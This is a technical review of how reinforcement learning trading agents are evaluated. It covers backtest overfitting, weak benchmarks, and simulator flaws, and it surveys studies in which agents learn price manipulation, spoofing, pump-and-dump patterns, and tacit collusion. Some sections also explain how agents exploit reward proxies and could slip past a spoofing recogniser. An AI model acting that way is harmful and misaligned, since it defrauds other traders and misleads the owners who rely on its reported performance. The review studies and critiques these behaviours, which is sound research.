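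A test that leaves out trading costs makes frequent trading look free. If trading costs 0.1% of the amount traded, an agent that trades half its account's value every day would pay about 12.6% of the account's value a year. The developer can rerun the trained agent at increasing cost levels until it no longer beats a simple portfolio. If its advantage disappears at a cost below what the broker charges, the agent has no real advantage.

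A simulator that doesn't model market impact lets an account of any size trade at the recorded prices. Apart from rounding to whole shares, a $10,000 account and a $10 billion account would earn the same percentage return. Running the agent at both sizes shows whether market impact is missing, and comparing the agent's orders with each stock's recorded trading volume shows whether the omission matters.

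### How many tries it takes to look skilled

A developer with a perfect simulator can still be misled by selection. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculated how good the best of many worthless strategies will look. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of zero, tested over $y$ years, gets an annual Sharpe ratio that varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{y}$. The best of $N$ independent strategies of this kind is expected to show a ratio of about

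$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{y}}\left[(1-c)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right) + c\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right)\right],$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, $e$ is about 2.718 and $c$ is about 0.577.

| Worthless strategies tried | Best Sharpe ratio, 1 year of data | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
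| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 1.03 |

Four rewards, five seeds and five sets of training parameters already make 100 agents. Agents trained on the same prices resemble one another, so these count as fewer than 100 independent tries, and the table overstates the effect. But an agent that can only buy stocks will have a positive Sharpe ratio in a rising market even without skill. For such agents, the information ratio is a better input to the formula, since it uses the return above a benchmark instead of the return above the risk-free rate. Bailey and colleagues note that the same statistics hold for it.

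The usual safeguard is to hold back some dates for a final test, but this works only once. A developer who tries 20 agents on the held-back dates and reports the best has used those dates to choose the agent. Even a developer who never tests on them knows roughly what happened, such as that stocks crashed in March 2020 and soon recovered, and that knowledge can influence the choice of inputs or rules.

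### The probability of backtest overfitting

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, proposed a way to measure the damage from selection. It asks how often the configuration that did best on one half of the data falls below the median on the other half. For 50 configurations tested over four years, the procedure is:

1. Put the daily returns in a table with one row per day and one column for every configuration tried.
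2. Cut the rows into 16 blocks of equal length, each about a quarter of a year.
3. Pick eight blocks for selection and leave the other eight for testing. There are 12,870 ways to do this, and the procedure uses all of them.
4. For each split, find the configuration with the best Sharpe ratio on the selection blocks and rank it among all 50 on the testing blocks, counting up from the worst. Dividing its rank by 51 gives the relative rank $\omega$.
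5. Compute $\lambda = \ln\frac{\omega}{1-\omega}$, which is negative when the chosen configuration falls below the median. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of splits with a negative $\lambda$.

Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting a selection process if the probability of overfitting is above 5%. They generated 1,000 days of random prices and searched 8,800 versions of a rule that trades on fixed days of the month. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and the probability of overfitting was 55%. When they added a real monthly pattern to the prices, the best version's Sharpe ratio rose only to 1.54, but the probability of overfitting fell to 13%. The procedure therefore distinguished two cases that looked alike in the backtest, though the 5% cut-off is strict enough that it would have rejected both.

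Each trained agent's returns in the table should all come from dates outside its training data. Otherwise, a network that has memorised the whole price history will rank highly in both halves of every split. The developer must also include failed configurations, because omitting them lowers the estimated probability of overfitting. Searching for an agent with a low estimate would turn the measure into another proxy to exploit, which Bailey and colleagues call a gross misuse.

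The procedure measures whether rankings persist, not whether the agent makes money or the simulator is sound. If a simulator omits fees, the agents that trade most will rank highly in every block, and the probability of overfitting will be close to zero. Exploiting the simulator can therefore make an agent look less overfitted, so the developer has to check the simulator first.

### The test applied to cryptocurrency agents

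*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading* (Gort, Liu and colleagues, 2022) applied this procedure to reinforcement learning agents that traded ten cryptocurrencies at five-minute intervals. The reward was the change in account value after a 0.3% fee on each trade. The agents trained on prices from 2 February to 30 April 2022, and the final test ran from 1 May to 27 June, a period in which the market crashed twice.

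They split the training period into five blocks, then trained on three and validated on the other two, in all ten combinations. With 50 sets of training parameters, that makes 500 training runs for one algorithm. They compared PPO, SAC and TD3 (an improved version of DDPG) but did not test DDPG itself. They also trained PPO with two conventional methods: *walk-forward* validation, which uses a single later period, and *k-fold* validation, which leaves out one block at a time. They rejected any agent whose probability of overfitting was 10% or more.

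| Agent or benchmark | Probability of overfitting | Result at 10% | Return in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, k-fold | 7.9% | Pass | −55.5% |
| PPO, ten combinations | 8.0% | Pass | −35.0% |
| TD3 | 9.6% | Pass | −59.1% |
| PPO, walk-forward | 17.5% | Reject | −49.4% |
| SAC | 21.3% | Reject | −59.5% |
| Equal weights | – | – | −47.8% |
| S&P cryptocurrency index | – | – | −50.8% |

Gort and colleagues conclude that less overfitted agents earned higher returns. Their results support this for one agent, the PPO agent trained on all ten combinations. The other two agents that passed the overfitting test lost more than an equal-weighted portfolio and more than the walk-forward agent, which failed the test. All five agents would have failed at the 5% cut-off that Bailey and colleagues suggest.

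Two details of the method probably made the agents look better than they were. Gort and colleagues averaged each configuration's returns over the ten validation sets before ranking. Those sets share dates, so the same price moves can enter both halves of a split and make the rankings look more stable than they are. The agents also had a safety rule that sold everything when a volatility index rose above 90.1. Gort and colleagues set that threshold to the index's average during the two crashes in the test period, which nobody could have known on 1 May. The equal-weight portfolio had no such rule, yet four of the five agents lost more than it did.

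### The early DDPG stock studies

Three studies established DDPG as a method for trading stocks. Xiong and colleagues introduced it in 2018, and Yang and colleagues combined it with PPO and A2C in an ensemble that they first presented in 2020. *A Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient-based Strategy for Stocks Portfolio Management* (Zhang, Jiang and Su, 2021) gave the critic a network with memory. All three studies reported that DDPG beat its benchmarks.

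| | Xiong and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stocks** | 30 in the Dow Jones index | 30 in the Dow Jones index | 8 US stocks |
| **Initial training data** | 2009–2015 | 2009–2015 | July 1999 – July 2016 |
| **Test** | January 2016 – September 2018 | January 2016 – May 2020 | July 1999 – July 2020 |
| **Trading costs** | None | 0.1% of each trade | $0.001 per share |
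| **DDPG's result** | 97.9% in total, Sharpe ratio 1.79 | 54.8% in total, Sharpe ratio 0.87 | 14.1% a year, Sharpe ratio 0.60 |
| **Benchmark** | Dow Jones: 54.3%, Sharpe ratio 1.27 | Dow Jones: 38.6%, Sharpe ratio 0.47 | Buy and hold: 4.4% a year, Sharpe ratio 0.27 |

Xiong and colleagues' simulator has no trading costs, so their result cannot show whether the agent would have made money after costs. It also cannot show whether the agent chose its stocks well. The Dow Jones index gives more weight to stocks with higher share prices, so a portfolio can beat it just by weighting the same 30 companies differently. An equal-weight portfolio of those companies would have been a more informative benchmark. The agent also kept training during the test. This is fair if it traded each day before learning from that day's prices, but Xiong and colleagues do not describe the order. They report an annual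 return of 22.24% in the text and 25.87% in the table, while the total gain over 2.75 years implies about 28%.

In the ensemble, the agent with the best Sharpe ratio over three months traded for the next three. The ensemble earned a Sharpe ratio of 1.30, against 1.12 for A2C, 1.10 for PPO and 0.87 for DDPG. The selection rule picked DDPG in only 5 of 18 quarters. An annual Sharpe ratio estimated from three months of returns has a standard error of about 2, so the rule had little basis for choosing among the three agents. A separate handwritten rule, which sold everything in turbulent markets, also helped limit losses in the crash of March 2020. The ensemble's largest drawdown was 9.7%, compared with 37.1% for the Dow Jones index. Yang and colleagues did not apply the same rule to the index portfolio, so this comparison does not show how much the agents had learned.

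Zhang and colleagues trained their agent on 17 of the 21 years in their backtest, so most of the backtest doesn't show how the agent performs on unseen prices. They also chose the eight stocks from lists consulted in December 2020, so all eight had survived until then. Their most surprising result was that the agent earned 14.1% a year with trading costs and 11.8% without. Chance differences between training runs could easily explain the gap, since the two figures come from separately trained agents. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the cost acted as a small penalty that taught the agent caution, but the cost was only a tenth of a cent per share, or 0.002% of a $50 share.

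Early results for DDPG were mixed. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning in Portfolio Management* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) found that a plain policy gradient method did better than DDPG and PPO on Chinese stocks. After a change to the training method, the policy gradient method also beat an equal-weight portfolio, though the test filled all orders at the closing price.

### Against simple portfolios

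Equal weighting requires no forecasts or training, so an agent that can't beat it adds nothing for its owner. Aarnio (2025) compared DDPG, A2C and PPO agents with equal weighting in *AI-Driven Portfolio Management*, a master's thesis at the University of Turku. Aarnio trained the agents on ten large US stocks with data from 2010 to 2019 and tested them on data from 2020 to 2024, with a trading cost of 0.1%.

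| | Return per year | Sharpe ratio | Largest drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 20.9% | 1.075 | 30.7% |
| DDPG | 19.6% | 0.916 | 32.5% |
| A2C | 17.6% | 0.840 | 33.4% |
| PPO | 17.1% | 0.805 | 31.9% |

DDPG changed its weights almost every day, and its trading costs were about 26 times those of equal weighting. To check whether chance could explain the differences in Sharpe ratio, Aarnio resampled the returns 1,000 times in month-long blocks. Differences that large appeared by chance in 46% to 51% of the samples, so the thesis does not show that DDPG is worse than equal weighting. A Sharpe ratio measured over five years has a standard error of about 0.45, so even a useful improvement could have gone unnoticed.

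Aarnio admits picking the ten stocks with hindsight but argues that the bias cancels out because the agents and the benchmark hold the same stocks. It may not cancel completely. The ten include Nvidia, which gained about 65% a year, and an equally weighted portfolio always has a tenth of its value in that stock. The ten also included no failing companies, so an agent that was good at avoiding them could not have benefited from that skill.

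More recent work also finds simple portfolios hard to beat. In *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions*, a PPO agent gained 190% from 2019 to 2023 at a cost of 0.1% per trade, while a benchmark that bought equal amounts of the same stocks and held them gained 244%. The agent trailed the benchmark at every cost level from 0.05% to 2%. During the rally from May 2020 to December 2021, the agent gained 145% and the benchmark 111%, so a study that covered only those months could have reported a clear win for reinforcement learning. The agent did worse than the benchmark in the other four periods, including March and April 2020, when it lost 9.8% and the benchmark gained 2.5%.

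*Beyond Model Capacity* (2026) found that momentum, a rule that buys the stocks that have recently risen most, was the hardest benchmark for its PPO agent to beat. The study warns against comparing an agent's return after costs with a benchmark's return before costs, because the difference measures the costs instead of the agent's choices. It reports results against both buy-and-hold and a regularly rebalanced equal-weight portfolio, because an agent can beat one and lose to the other. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) recommends a longer list of benchmarks, including the whole market, a portfolio that shrinks its positions when volatility rises, and not trading at all.

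Some studies do report success. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation* ran ten backtests on sector indices of the S&P 500, and its agent beat *mean-variance optimisation*, which computes portfolio weights from estimated returns and correlations. This is a weaker benchmark than it sounds. Aarnio cites well-known work from 2009 showing that such methods often fail to beat equal weighting on new data because their estimates contain so much error. The backtests also appear to have left out trading costs, which the study describes as something a developer could easily add to its simulator. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* describes a stronger result from AlphaPortfolio, a reinforcement learning system that achieved large risk-adjusted returns on dates after its training period. So reinforcement learning may be able to beat simple portfolios, but the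 DDPG studies above are weak evidence that DDPG can.

### A test protocol

The order of the tests matters, because a flaw in the simulator can distort every later result. A developer could proceed as follows.

1. **Run simple rules through the simulator.** Hold cash, hold equal weights and trade at random, then check several days of account values by hand. Random trading should trail equal weighting by roughly its trading costs. *Stop if* it regularly does better, or if the account values do not add up.

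2. **Train agents on prices that nobody could predict.** Subtract each stock's average return and shuffle the order of the days, keeping all stocks' returns for a day together. Test the agents on shuffled days that they did not train on. *Stop if* they still make money on average, since the profit must come from a leak or a bug.

3. **Remove the shortcuts.** Delete later data and compare the weights, restore delisted stocks, fill orders on the next day, and charge realistic costs and then double those costs. *Stop if* any weight changes when later data disappear, or if realistic trading removes the agent's advantage over equal weighting.

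4. **Compare every seed with simple portfolios.** Include equal weights, buy-and-hold, momentum and the owner's present portfolio, all after costs. If the agent has a handwritten crash rule, give the benchmarks the same rule. *Stop if* the median seed fails to beat the best of them. A single excellent seed is what selection would produce from worthless agents.

5. **Estimate the probability of backtest overfitting.** Use the complete log of everything the developer tried, including abandoned rewards and periods. *Stop if* the probability is above 5% or the log has gaps. Do not then search for a version that passes.

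6. **Measure what the owner cares about.** Run the agent through the worst periods in the data and through invented crashes that are worse. *Stop if* it breaks a limit that the owner set in advance. With a 15% drawdown limit, all of Aarnio's agents would fail here, and so would the equal-weight portfolio.

7. **Freeze the agent and test it once on new dates.** Write down the pass mark beforehand. The cleanest dates are ones that have not happened yet. Bailey and colleagues praise two researchers, Leinweber and Sisk, who presented a strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results six months later. *Stop if* the agent misses the mark, and do not use those dates again for a revised version. One year of data leaves a standard error of about 1 on the Sharpe ratio, so passing mainly shows that the agent is not broken. It justifies a small, supervised live trial but not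 a full-sized account.

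## When the agent's own orders move the price

An agent that trades a large account or a thinly traded stock changes the prices that determine its reward. It can raise its portfolio return by moving prices as well as by forecasting them. It cannot learn to do this from recorded prices alone, but it can learn to in a simulator that includes market impact, or in a live account if it keeps training there.

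### How buying creates a paper gain

Suppose an agent holds 10,000 shares of a stock at $100 and buys 1,000 more. Its order pushes the price evenly up to $100.50, so it pays $100.25 a share on average, or $100,250 in total. Marking to market now values all 11,000 shares at $100.50, which gives a gain in dollars of

$$11{,}000 \times 100.50 - 10{,}000 \times 100 - 100{,}250 = 5{,}250.$$

Nearly all of this gain comes from the shares the agent already owned. If the price later returns to $100, the agent records a loss of $5,500. Over the two steps it loses $250, because it paid $100.25 each for shares that are worth $100.

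Without discounting, the agent gains nothing from this trade as long as the price falls back before the training episode ends. With discounting, the gain counts in full and the later loss counts for less. At a discount factor of 0.99, the purchase adds −$195 to the total reward if the price falls back the next day, $20 if it takes five days and $752 if it takes 20. In general, the trade raises the discounted reward when

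$$\gamma^n < \frac{H + q/2}{H + q},$$

where $H$ is the number of shares already held, $q$ the number bought and $n$ the number of days until the price falls back. The right-hand side approaches 1 as the holding grows. For an agent with 100,000 shares, the same purchase adds $255 even if the price falls back the next day. Each purchase also leaves the agent with more shares to mark up next time, so it has a reason to repeat the trade until its cash runs out.

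The effect is stronger at the end of an episode. If the agent buys on the last day and the simulator values its shares at the last price, the agent keeps the $5,250 and never records the loss. The developer can prevent this by making the agent sell everything at the end, as long as the sale also moves the price. Suppose every 1,000 shares traded move the price permanently by $0.50 in either direction. Selling 11,000 shares from $100.50 then brings in $1,075,250. Without the purchase, the agent would sell 10,000 shares from $100 for $975,000 and still have the $100,250 in cash, for the same total.

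Some fund managers buy at quarter-end because a bonus date works like the end of an episode. With monthly scoring, a purchase on the last day adds $5,250 to the first month's gain. The price falls back in the second month, and hiding the loss takes a second purchase, which leaves that month with a gain of $250. A manager with a 20% bonus would collect $1,050 and then $50, and would probably keep both when the purchases stopped and the loss appeared. An agent has the same incentive if its reward arrives monthly and its training stops at a month-end.

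A critic with limited data may also learn the gain from buying long before it learns the loss that follows. The $5,250 gain is 0.48% of a $1.1 million account. If the account's daily returns have a standard deviation of 1%, an average gain of that size is two standard errors from zero after about 18 such purchases, whereas the stock-picking advantage of 0.03% a day in the earlier example needed 4,400 days. But if the price drifts back over 20 days, the loss is only 0.025% a day, which is about as hard to detect as the stock-picking advantage. This problem would appear in the trading record as a price that tends to fall back after the agent's own purchases.

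### A direct test with DDPG

When impact is permanent and proportional to order size, buying shares and selling them again earns nothing, as the forced sale above illustrates. Other forms of impact can make a round trip profitable. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) tested whether DDPG would find such a trade. In its simulated market, an order of size $v$ moves the price permanently by $0.0001\,|v|^{0.1}$ and costs the trader a further $0.0003\,v^2$. Buying 0.07 of a share therefore moves the price 77% as far as buying a whole share, at 0.5% of that further cost. A trader can lift the price with many tiny purchases and then sell everything at once.

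The agent saw only its holdings, the time step and the price. It trained for 500 episodes of 21 steps and had to finish each episode with no shares. It learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything on the last. In 1,000 new simulations it earned an average of 0.0005 in the model's currency, about the most that 20 equal purchases and a single sale can earn under these formulas. A numerical optimiser that was given the market's true parameters averaged about 0.0025 with a more complicated pattern of trades.

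Tsaknaki and colleagues also compared DDPG with a method that was given the correct equations but had to estimate their parameters from simulated orders. With 500 orders, this method lost money on average at every level of volatility. With 5,000, it earned less than DDPG at medium volatility and more at low volatility. At the highest level, which the researchers based on Microsoft's share price, none of the methods earned a statistically significant profit. The medium level, where DDPG did best by comparison, is less than a fifth of the highest level.

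The experiment's reward formula has a weakness. It adds the value of shares when the agent buys them, even though a purchase costs money, and subtracts their value when the agent sells. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed the sign, the agent sold for 20 steps and bought everything back at the end. Discounting alone could produce both this pattern and the one seen with the original sign. At the discount factor of 0.99, the final trade counts for 82% as much as the first, so the agent benefits from collecting early and paying late, even in a market where orders do not move prices. A run with market impact switched off would show how much of the behaviour comes from manipulation. The profits were real within the simulation, so DDPG can arrive at a manipulative strategy, but the experiment does not establish that it did so by learning that manipulation is profitable.

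### Spoofing as the best plan in a small model

A trader can also move prices without buying anything. On most exchanges, traders post *limit orders*, which are offers to buy or sell at a stated price, and everyone can see how many are waiting. *Spoofing* means posting such orders with the intention of cancelling them before anyone accepts. A spoofer who owns a stock might post large buy orders just below the current price. Other traders take them for real demand and raise their own bids, and the spoofer sells to them and cancels the fake orders. Regulators treat this as illegal. (The legal definition depends on intent, which is awkward for an agent that may have none.)

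Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015), in *Learning Unfair Trading*, asked when spoofing is the best plan for a trader who wants to grow an investment account quickly. Their trader moves around a small grid whose squares are levels of growth. One square is blocked, representing a contract the trader cannot buy because nobody is selling. Spoofing moves the block out of the way. Each trade subtracts 1 from the trader's reward, and reaching the target adds 1. The model is small enough to solve exactly, so the trader does not have to learn by trial and error.

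When spoofing cost the same as honest trading, it was among the best actions in most squares. From one of them, a spoofer reached the target in two steps and an honest trader in four. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues then raised the cost of every manipulative action to 4.53, as if a regulator had imposed fines, and only honest actions remained optimal. The figure of 4.53 makes sense if the trader keeps receiving a reward of 1 in every period after reaching the target, which makes the target worth 20 at their discount factor of 0.95. From the square in the example, the honest route is then worth 12.58 and the spoofing route is worth 17.10 minus the cost of the spoofing action, so the honest route is better once that action costs more than 4.52.

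This assumes that the trader pays the fine every time. The fine is about 3.5, the excess over the normal cost of 1. If the regulator caught one attempt in ten, the fine would have to be about 35 to have the same effect on a trader who cares only about the average outcome. Making spoofing less reliable worked less well than fines. Even when spoofing moved the block only one time in ten, it remained among the best actions in several squares. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues found much the same for *pinging*, in which high-speed traders post orders and cancel them almost instantly to detect large hidden orders.

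In simulated 92-day periods of rising markets, based on closing prices of the S&P 500 and the NASDAQ Composite, spoofing earned 7.68% on average, honest trading 6.85% and buying and holding 5.83%. These differences are small next to the standard deviations of 4 to 6 percentage points. More importantly, the model assumes that spoofing works and includes it among the trader's available actions, so the results can show when a trader would choose manipulation but not whether an agent would discover it without being given the option.

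### An agent that found spoofing by itself

*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) removed most of that assumption by simulating the whole market. The simulation contained 500 traders who placed random orders around a private estimate of the stock's value, and 500 who bought when the price was below their estimate and sold when above. Ten high-speed traders predicted short-term price moves from the balance of buy and sell orders. Fake orders could fool these ten, but no rule in the simulator made spoofing raise the price.

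Byrd first wrote a spoofing program by hand to confirm that spoofing was profitable in this market and to produce examples of it. Byrd then used the recorded orders to train a recogniser, a neural network that takes a trader's last 20 orders and cancellations and gives a score between 0 and 1. The data contained about 2.6 million sequences, of which 3.2% came from the spoofing program. The recogniser missed one case of spoofing and raised 36 false alarms on the 20% of sequences held back for testing. It needed only two inputs for each action, whether it was an order or a cancellation and whether it was on the buying or selling side.

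The learning agent used *tabular Q-learning*, which keeps a table with one estimated value for each combination of state and action and needs no neural network. The state was a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent held shares and whether it had unfilled orders. The agent could buy at once, post a buy order slightly below the current price, refresh that order, cancel it, sell, or do nothing. Its reward was booked profit minus a small cost for every message to the exchange. Byrd trained the agent for ten simulated days, tested it for another ten, and repeated the experiment ten times.

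A restricted version that could not post or cancel waiting orders made a modest profit, and the recogniser's score stayed near zero. The unrestricted version learned to spoof. Its profit depended on the size of its waiting orders, from $23,644 a day with 750 shares to $120,997 with 1,500. Byrd's hand-coded spoofing program made $88,985 a day. The unrestricted version also had rare but very large losses, probably when someone accepted its fake orders.

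The experiment's design helped the agent learn to spoof. Byrd gave it the same states and actions that a second handwritten spoofing rule used, including a large order placed just where a spoofer would want it, so the agent had to find only the right sequence of actions. The ten high-speed traders also followed a fixed rule and never learned to distrust the agent's orders, whereas real traders might after losing hundreds of thousands of dollars a day.

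### Paying the agent less for spoofing

Byrd next used the recogniser to change what the agent learned. The first method, *reward shaping*, reduced the reward for closing a profitable position:

$$r' = r \times (1 - \Theta),$$

where $\Theta$ is the recogniser's score for the latest 20 actions. The second, *action reranking*, left the reward alone and reduced the estimated value of any action that would raise the score, which usually made the agent less likely to choose it. Byrd ran both versions with the full set of actions. The table gives average profits per simulated day, with waiting orders of 2,500 shares for the learning agents that could post them.

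| Agent | Agent's profit | Recogniser's score | High-speed traders' result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten honest rule | $517 | 0.000 | −$1,654 |
| Learning agent, cannot cancel | $405 | 0.000 | −$1,776 |
| Handwritten spoofing rule | $48,627 | 0.842 | −$158,853 |
| Learning agent, unrestricted | $61,764 | 0.755 | −$756,587 |
| With reward shaping | $19,987 | 0.072 | −$86,130 |
| With action reranking | $21,871 | 0.043 | −$83,964 |

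With reward shaping, the agent earned 68% less profit than the unrestricted agent, and with action reranking it earned 65% less. Both methods also eliminated the enormous losses. Byrd concludes that the agents stayed profitable without learning to spoof.

The profits cast some doubt on that conclusion. The corrected agents still earned about 40 times as much as the honest rule, and the high-speed traders still lost about 50 times as much as they did to honest agents. Perhaps the agents found a legitimate way to use waiting orders, or a form of manipulation missing from the recogniser's examples, which all came from variants of one handwritten strategy. Byrd acknowledges that the method can only suppress behaviour that the recogniser detects. Byrd also equates spoofing with a high score in the study, so a low score is another proxy and doesn't rule out manipulation.

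The shaping formula is also weak when manipulation is very profitable. At a score of 0.755, the unrestricted agent would keep roughly a quarter of its reward, or $15,000 a day, far more than the $405 it could earn without waiting orders. The score would have to exceed 0.993 for honest trading to earn more. Because the formula only scales profits down, a shaped agent still has a reason to look for strategies that are lucrative and only slightly suspicious. A fixed penalty larger than any possible gain would not have this weakness, but false alarms would then penalize honest trading more heavily.

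### Manipulators by design

Some later studies assign an agent the role of manipulator. In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026) trained three types of trader on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. The "rational" trader's reward penalised volatility and turnover, the "herd-follower" earned a bonus for following recent price trends, and the "manipulator" earned a bonus for every change in its position and put little weight on later rewards. The manipulators had the fewest periods of large losses, but those periods lasted the longest.

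These manipulators' trades did not affect prices, so they could not manipulate the market. The bonus rewarded them for trading often, which made them a rough stand-in for people who trade with themselves to fake activity. Aldridge and colleagues describe the work as a pilot, with one training run per configuration and results judged partly by eye. On two of the three coins, one version of the rational trader learned to hold nothing. The study illustrates how a reward shapes a trading style, but it provides no evidence that an agent rewarded for profit would turn to manipulation.

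*Your Agent Says Yes* (2026) has a similar limit. It assigns its agents roles in a pump-and-dump scheme, in which promoters talk up an asset and then sell it to their followers, and guides them through the stages. Its more useful result is that a filter on transactions intervened most strongly against suspected schemes but let most of the recorded events through. The filter did not cover the agents' messages. Tsaknaki and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Takanobu Mizuta that comes closer to independent discovery. In it, a genetic algorithm, which improves strategies through mutation and selection, found a pump-and-dump pattern in a simulated market with trend-following traders.

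### How two agents can trade like a cartel

With several learning agents, each one's orders also change what the others earn. Suppose two traders both know that a stock is worth $1 more than its price, and every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $0.10. The more they buy, the less profit remains on each share.

| | Shares bought | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 3,333 each | $1,111 each |
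| Both hold back | 2,500 each | $1,250 each |
| One holds back, the other cheats | 2,500 and 3,750 | $938 and $1,406 |

Holding back raises both traders' profits by 12.5%, but each can gain another $156 by cheating. If the other trader responds by competing normally for the next period, the cheater loses $139, which is too little to deter cheating, but two periods of competition are enough.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a more elaborate version with tabular Q-learning agents. The agents know the asset's value but cannot communicate. They trade alongside noise traders, who buy and sell at random; investors who buy more when the price is low and ignore news about the asset's value; and a market maker, who sets the price from the total orders. The paper measures collusion on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit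 and 1 is the profit of a perfect cartel.

With little noise and many investors who ignored news, two agents reached about 0.75, with profits about 10% above the competitive level. They sustained these profits through punishment. When Dou and colleagues forced one agent to trade too aggressively for one period, both agents traded aggressively in the next and lost money. The agents also reacted to large price moves caused by random orders, but ignored small ones. When Dou and colleagues removed the last price from the agents' state, the collusion disappeared because the agents could no longer detect cheating.

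The agents learned this without any concept of a rival or a punishment. Early in training they act mostly at random, and aggressive trading is the most profitable choice on average. As they act less randomly, both settle into trading aggressively, which produces extreme prices and low profits. The value of aggressive trading after a moderate price then gradually falls, because it keeps leading back to this outcome. Eventually cautious trading has the higher value after a moderate price, while aggressive trading remains the best response to an extreme one, and together these habits discourage aggression as a threat would.

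With heavy noise, the agents also earned cartel-like profits, but for a different reason. An aggressive order can lose a lot of money when random trades go against it. The agent then lowers its estimate of the action's value and avoids it, so it never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. After a lucky result, the agent repeats the action and its estimate returns to normal, so bad luck distorts its estimates for longer than good luck does. Since large orders have the most variable results, the agents tend to abandon them and trade cautiously. If one agent is forced to cheat, the other does not respond. Dou and colleagues call the first route "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". Collusion was weaker between the two noise levels.

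Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, argue that profits alone cannot show whether agents collude. They copied a running market, forced one trader to cheat in the copy and compared the rival's behavior in the two markets. At normal noise, their Q-learning traders closed 86% of the gap between competitive trading and a cartel, yet the rival never reacted and cheating was profitable. Agents that considered only the current period traded even more cautiously, although future punishment could not have influenced them. At low noise, the rival reacted weakly and cheating was still profitable.

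This result is compatible with the theory of Dou and colleagues, in which punishment works only when many investors ignore the news, because the market that Tran and Yu describe has no such investors. But it makes the first route look narrower, since that route needs a particular kind of market as well as low noise. The two routes also need different remedies, because better exploration would remove the learning bias but might help agents find strategies based on punishment.

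### Agents that plan and create bubbles

The basic Q-learning agent only reacts to past results. Goldstein explains in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that the same three economists later gave their agents some ability to anticipate what would happen next, in a market that also contained traders who buy after prices rise. When the asset's true value went up, the planning agents together pushed the price above it, then sold as the price came back down. Like the colluding agents, they coordinated without communicating.

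Trend-followers make this profitable. In the example with 10,000 shares, an agent that buys 1,000 more at an average of $100.25 earns nothing if selling them pushes the price back down by the same amount. If its purchase attracts others who raise the price by a further $1, it sells at an average of $101.25 and makes $1,000 at their expense. When there are several agents, each has an incentive to sell before the others. Goldstein says that something like the punishment strategies holds the group together but isn't enough to sustain a bubble. The account includes no figure for the size of the bubbles or the extra profit, so it is hard to judge how serious the effect would be outside the simulation.

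### Would DDPG agents learn the same things?

Only one of these experiments used DDPG, and most used simpler methods.

| Study | Learning method | Orders move prices | Learning agents per market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martínez-Miranda and colleagues | Exact solution of a known model | Built-in effect of spoofing | One |
| Byrd | Tabular Q-learning | Yes | One |
| Dou and colleagues | Tabular Q-learning | Yes | Two to nine |
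| Goldstein | Q-learning with planning | Yes | Several |
| Tran and Yu | Tabular Q-learning; policy gradients for language models | Yes | Usually two |
| Aldridge and colleagues | DQN; policy gradient | No | One |
| Tsaknaki and colleagues | DDPG | Yes | One |

Spoofing transfers least well to the portfolio agents in this field. Their actions are portfolio weights, usually set once a day, so they cannot post an order and cancel it. They resemble Byrd's restricted agent, which never learned to spoof. A DDPG agent that chose the size and price of limit orders could in principle learn to spoof. Reward shaping would work with such an agent without modification, but action reranking requires a list of actions to compare, which DDPG does not have.

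The learning bias that Dou and colleagues found depends on features that DDPG lacks. When an agent stores its value estimates in a table, a bad result for one action changes only that action's estimate, which then stays the same until the agent tries the action again. DDPG's critic is a neural network, so results from similar actions also change the estimate, and it trains repeatedly on old experience from a replay buffer. DDPG also tends to overestimate the value of the actions its actor chooses, which could make the agents trade more aggressively instead of less. But DDPG explores only near its current action, so an agent that has become cautious may never test a much larger order. Determining the net effect would require an experiment.

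Punishment strategies are even harder to judge. A DDPG actor can respond differently to moderate and extreme prices, as the strategy requires. But when two such agents learn at once, each one's replay buffer fills with transitions from when its rival behaved differently, so its critic learns from the rival's outdated behavior. None of the studies above had several DDPG agents trade against one another.

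The closest evidence on neural networks comes from Tran and Yu, who also trained small language models to trade and to set prices, using a policy gradient method without a critic. In trading, one model reached cartel-level profits just by ordering an amount equal to the asset's value, and it traded the same way when it had no rival. In the pricing game, models trained against copies of themselves learned to ignore their rival, while some of those trained against a rival that kept undercutting them learned to match its price cuts. Agents seem to learn punishment from particular opponents, and DDPG agents trained alone on past prices would have no opponents to learn it from.

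The usual objection to the collusion results is that the agents learn too slowly. The agents of Dou and colleagues needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods before their strategies settled. If each period is one second of US stock trading, that takes between three and a half and about 8,500 years. Such agents are therefore unlikely to learn to collude in a live market, but a firm could train them in a simulator first. All the simulations in one of the experiments took at most six hours on 400 processor cores. The agents' live rivals would then have to behave much like the simulated ones, which is more plausible if many firms buy their software from the same supplier. Byrd's agent learned to spoof much faster, in ten simulated days, because it had only a few states and actions to try and the reward for success was huge.

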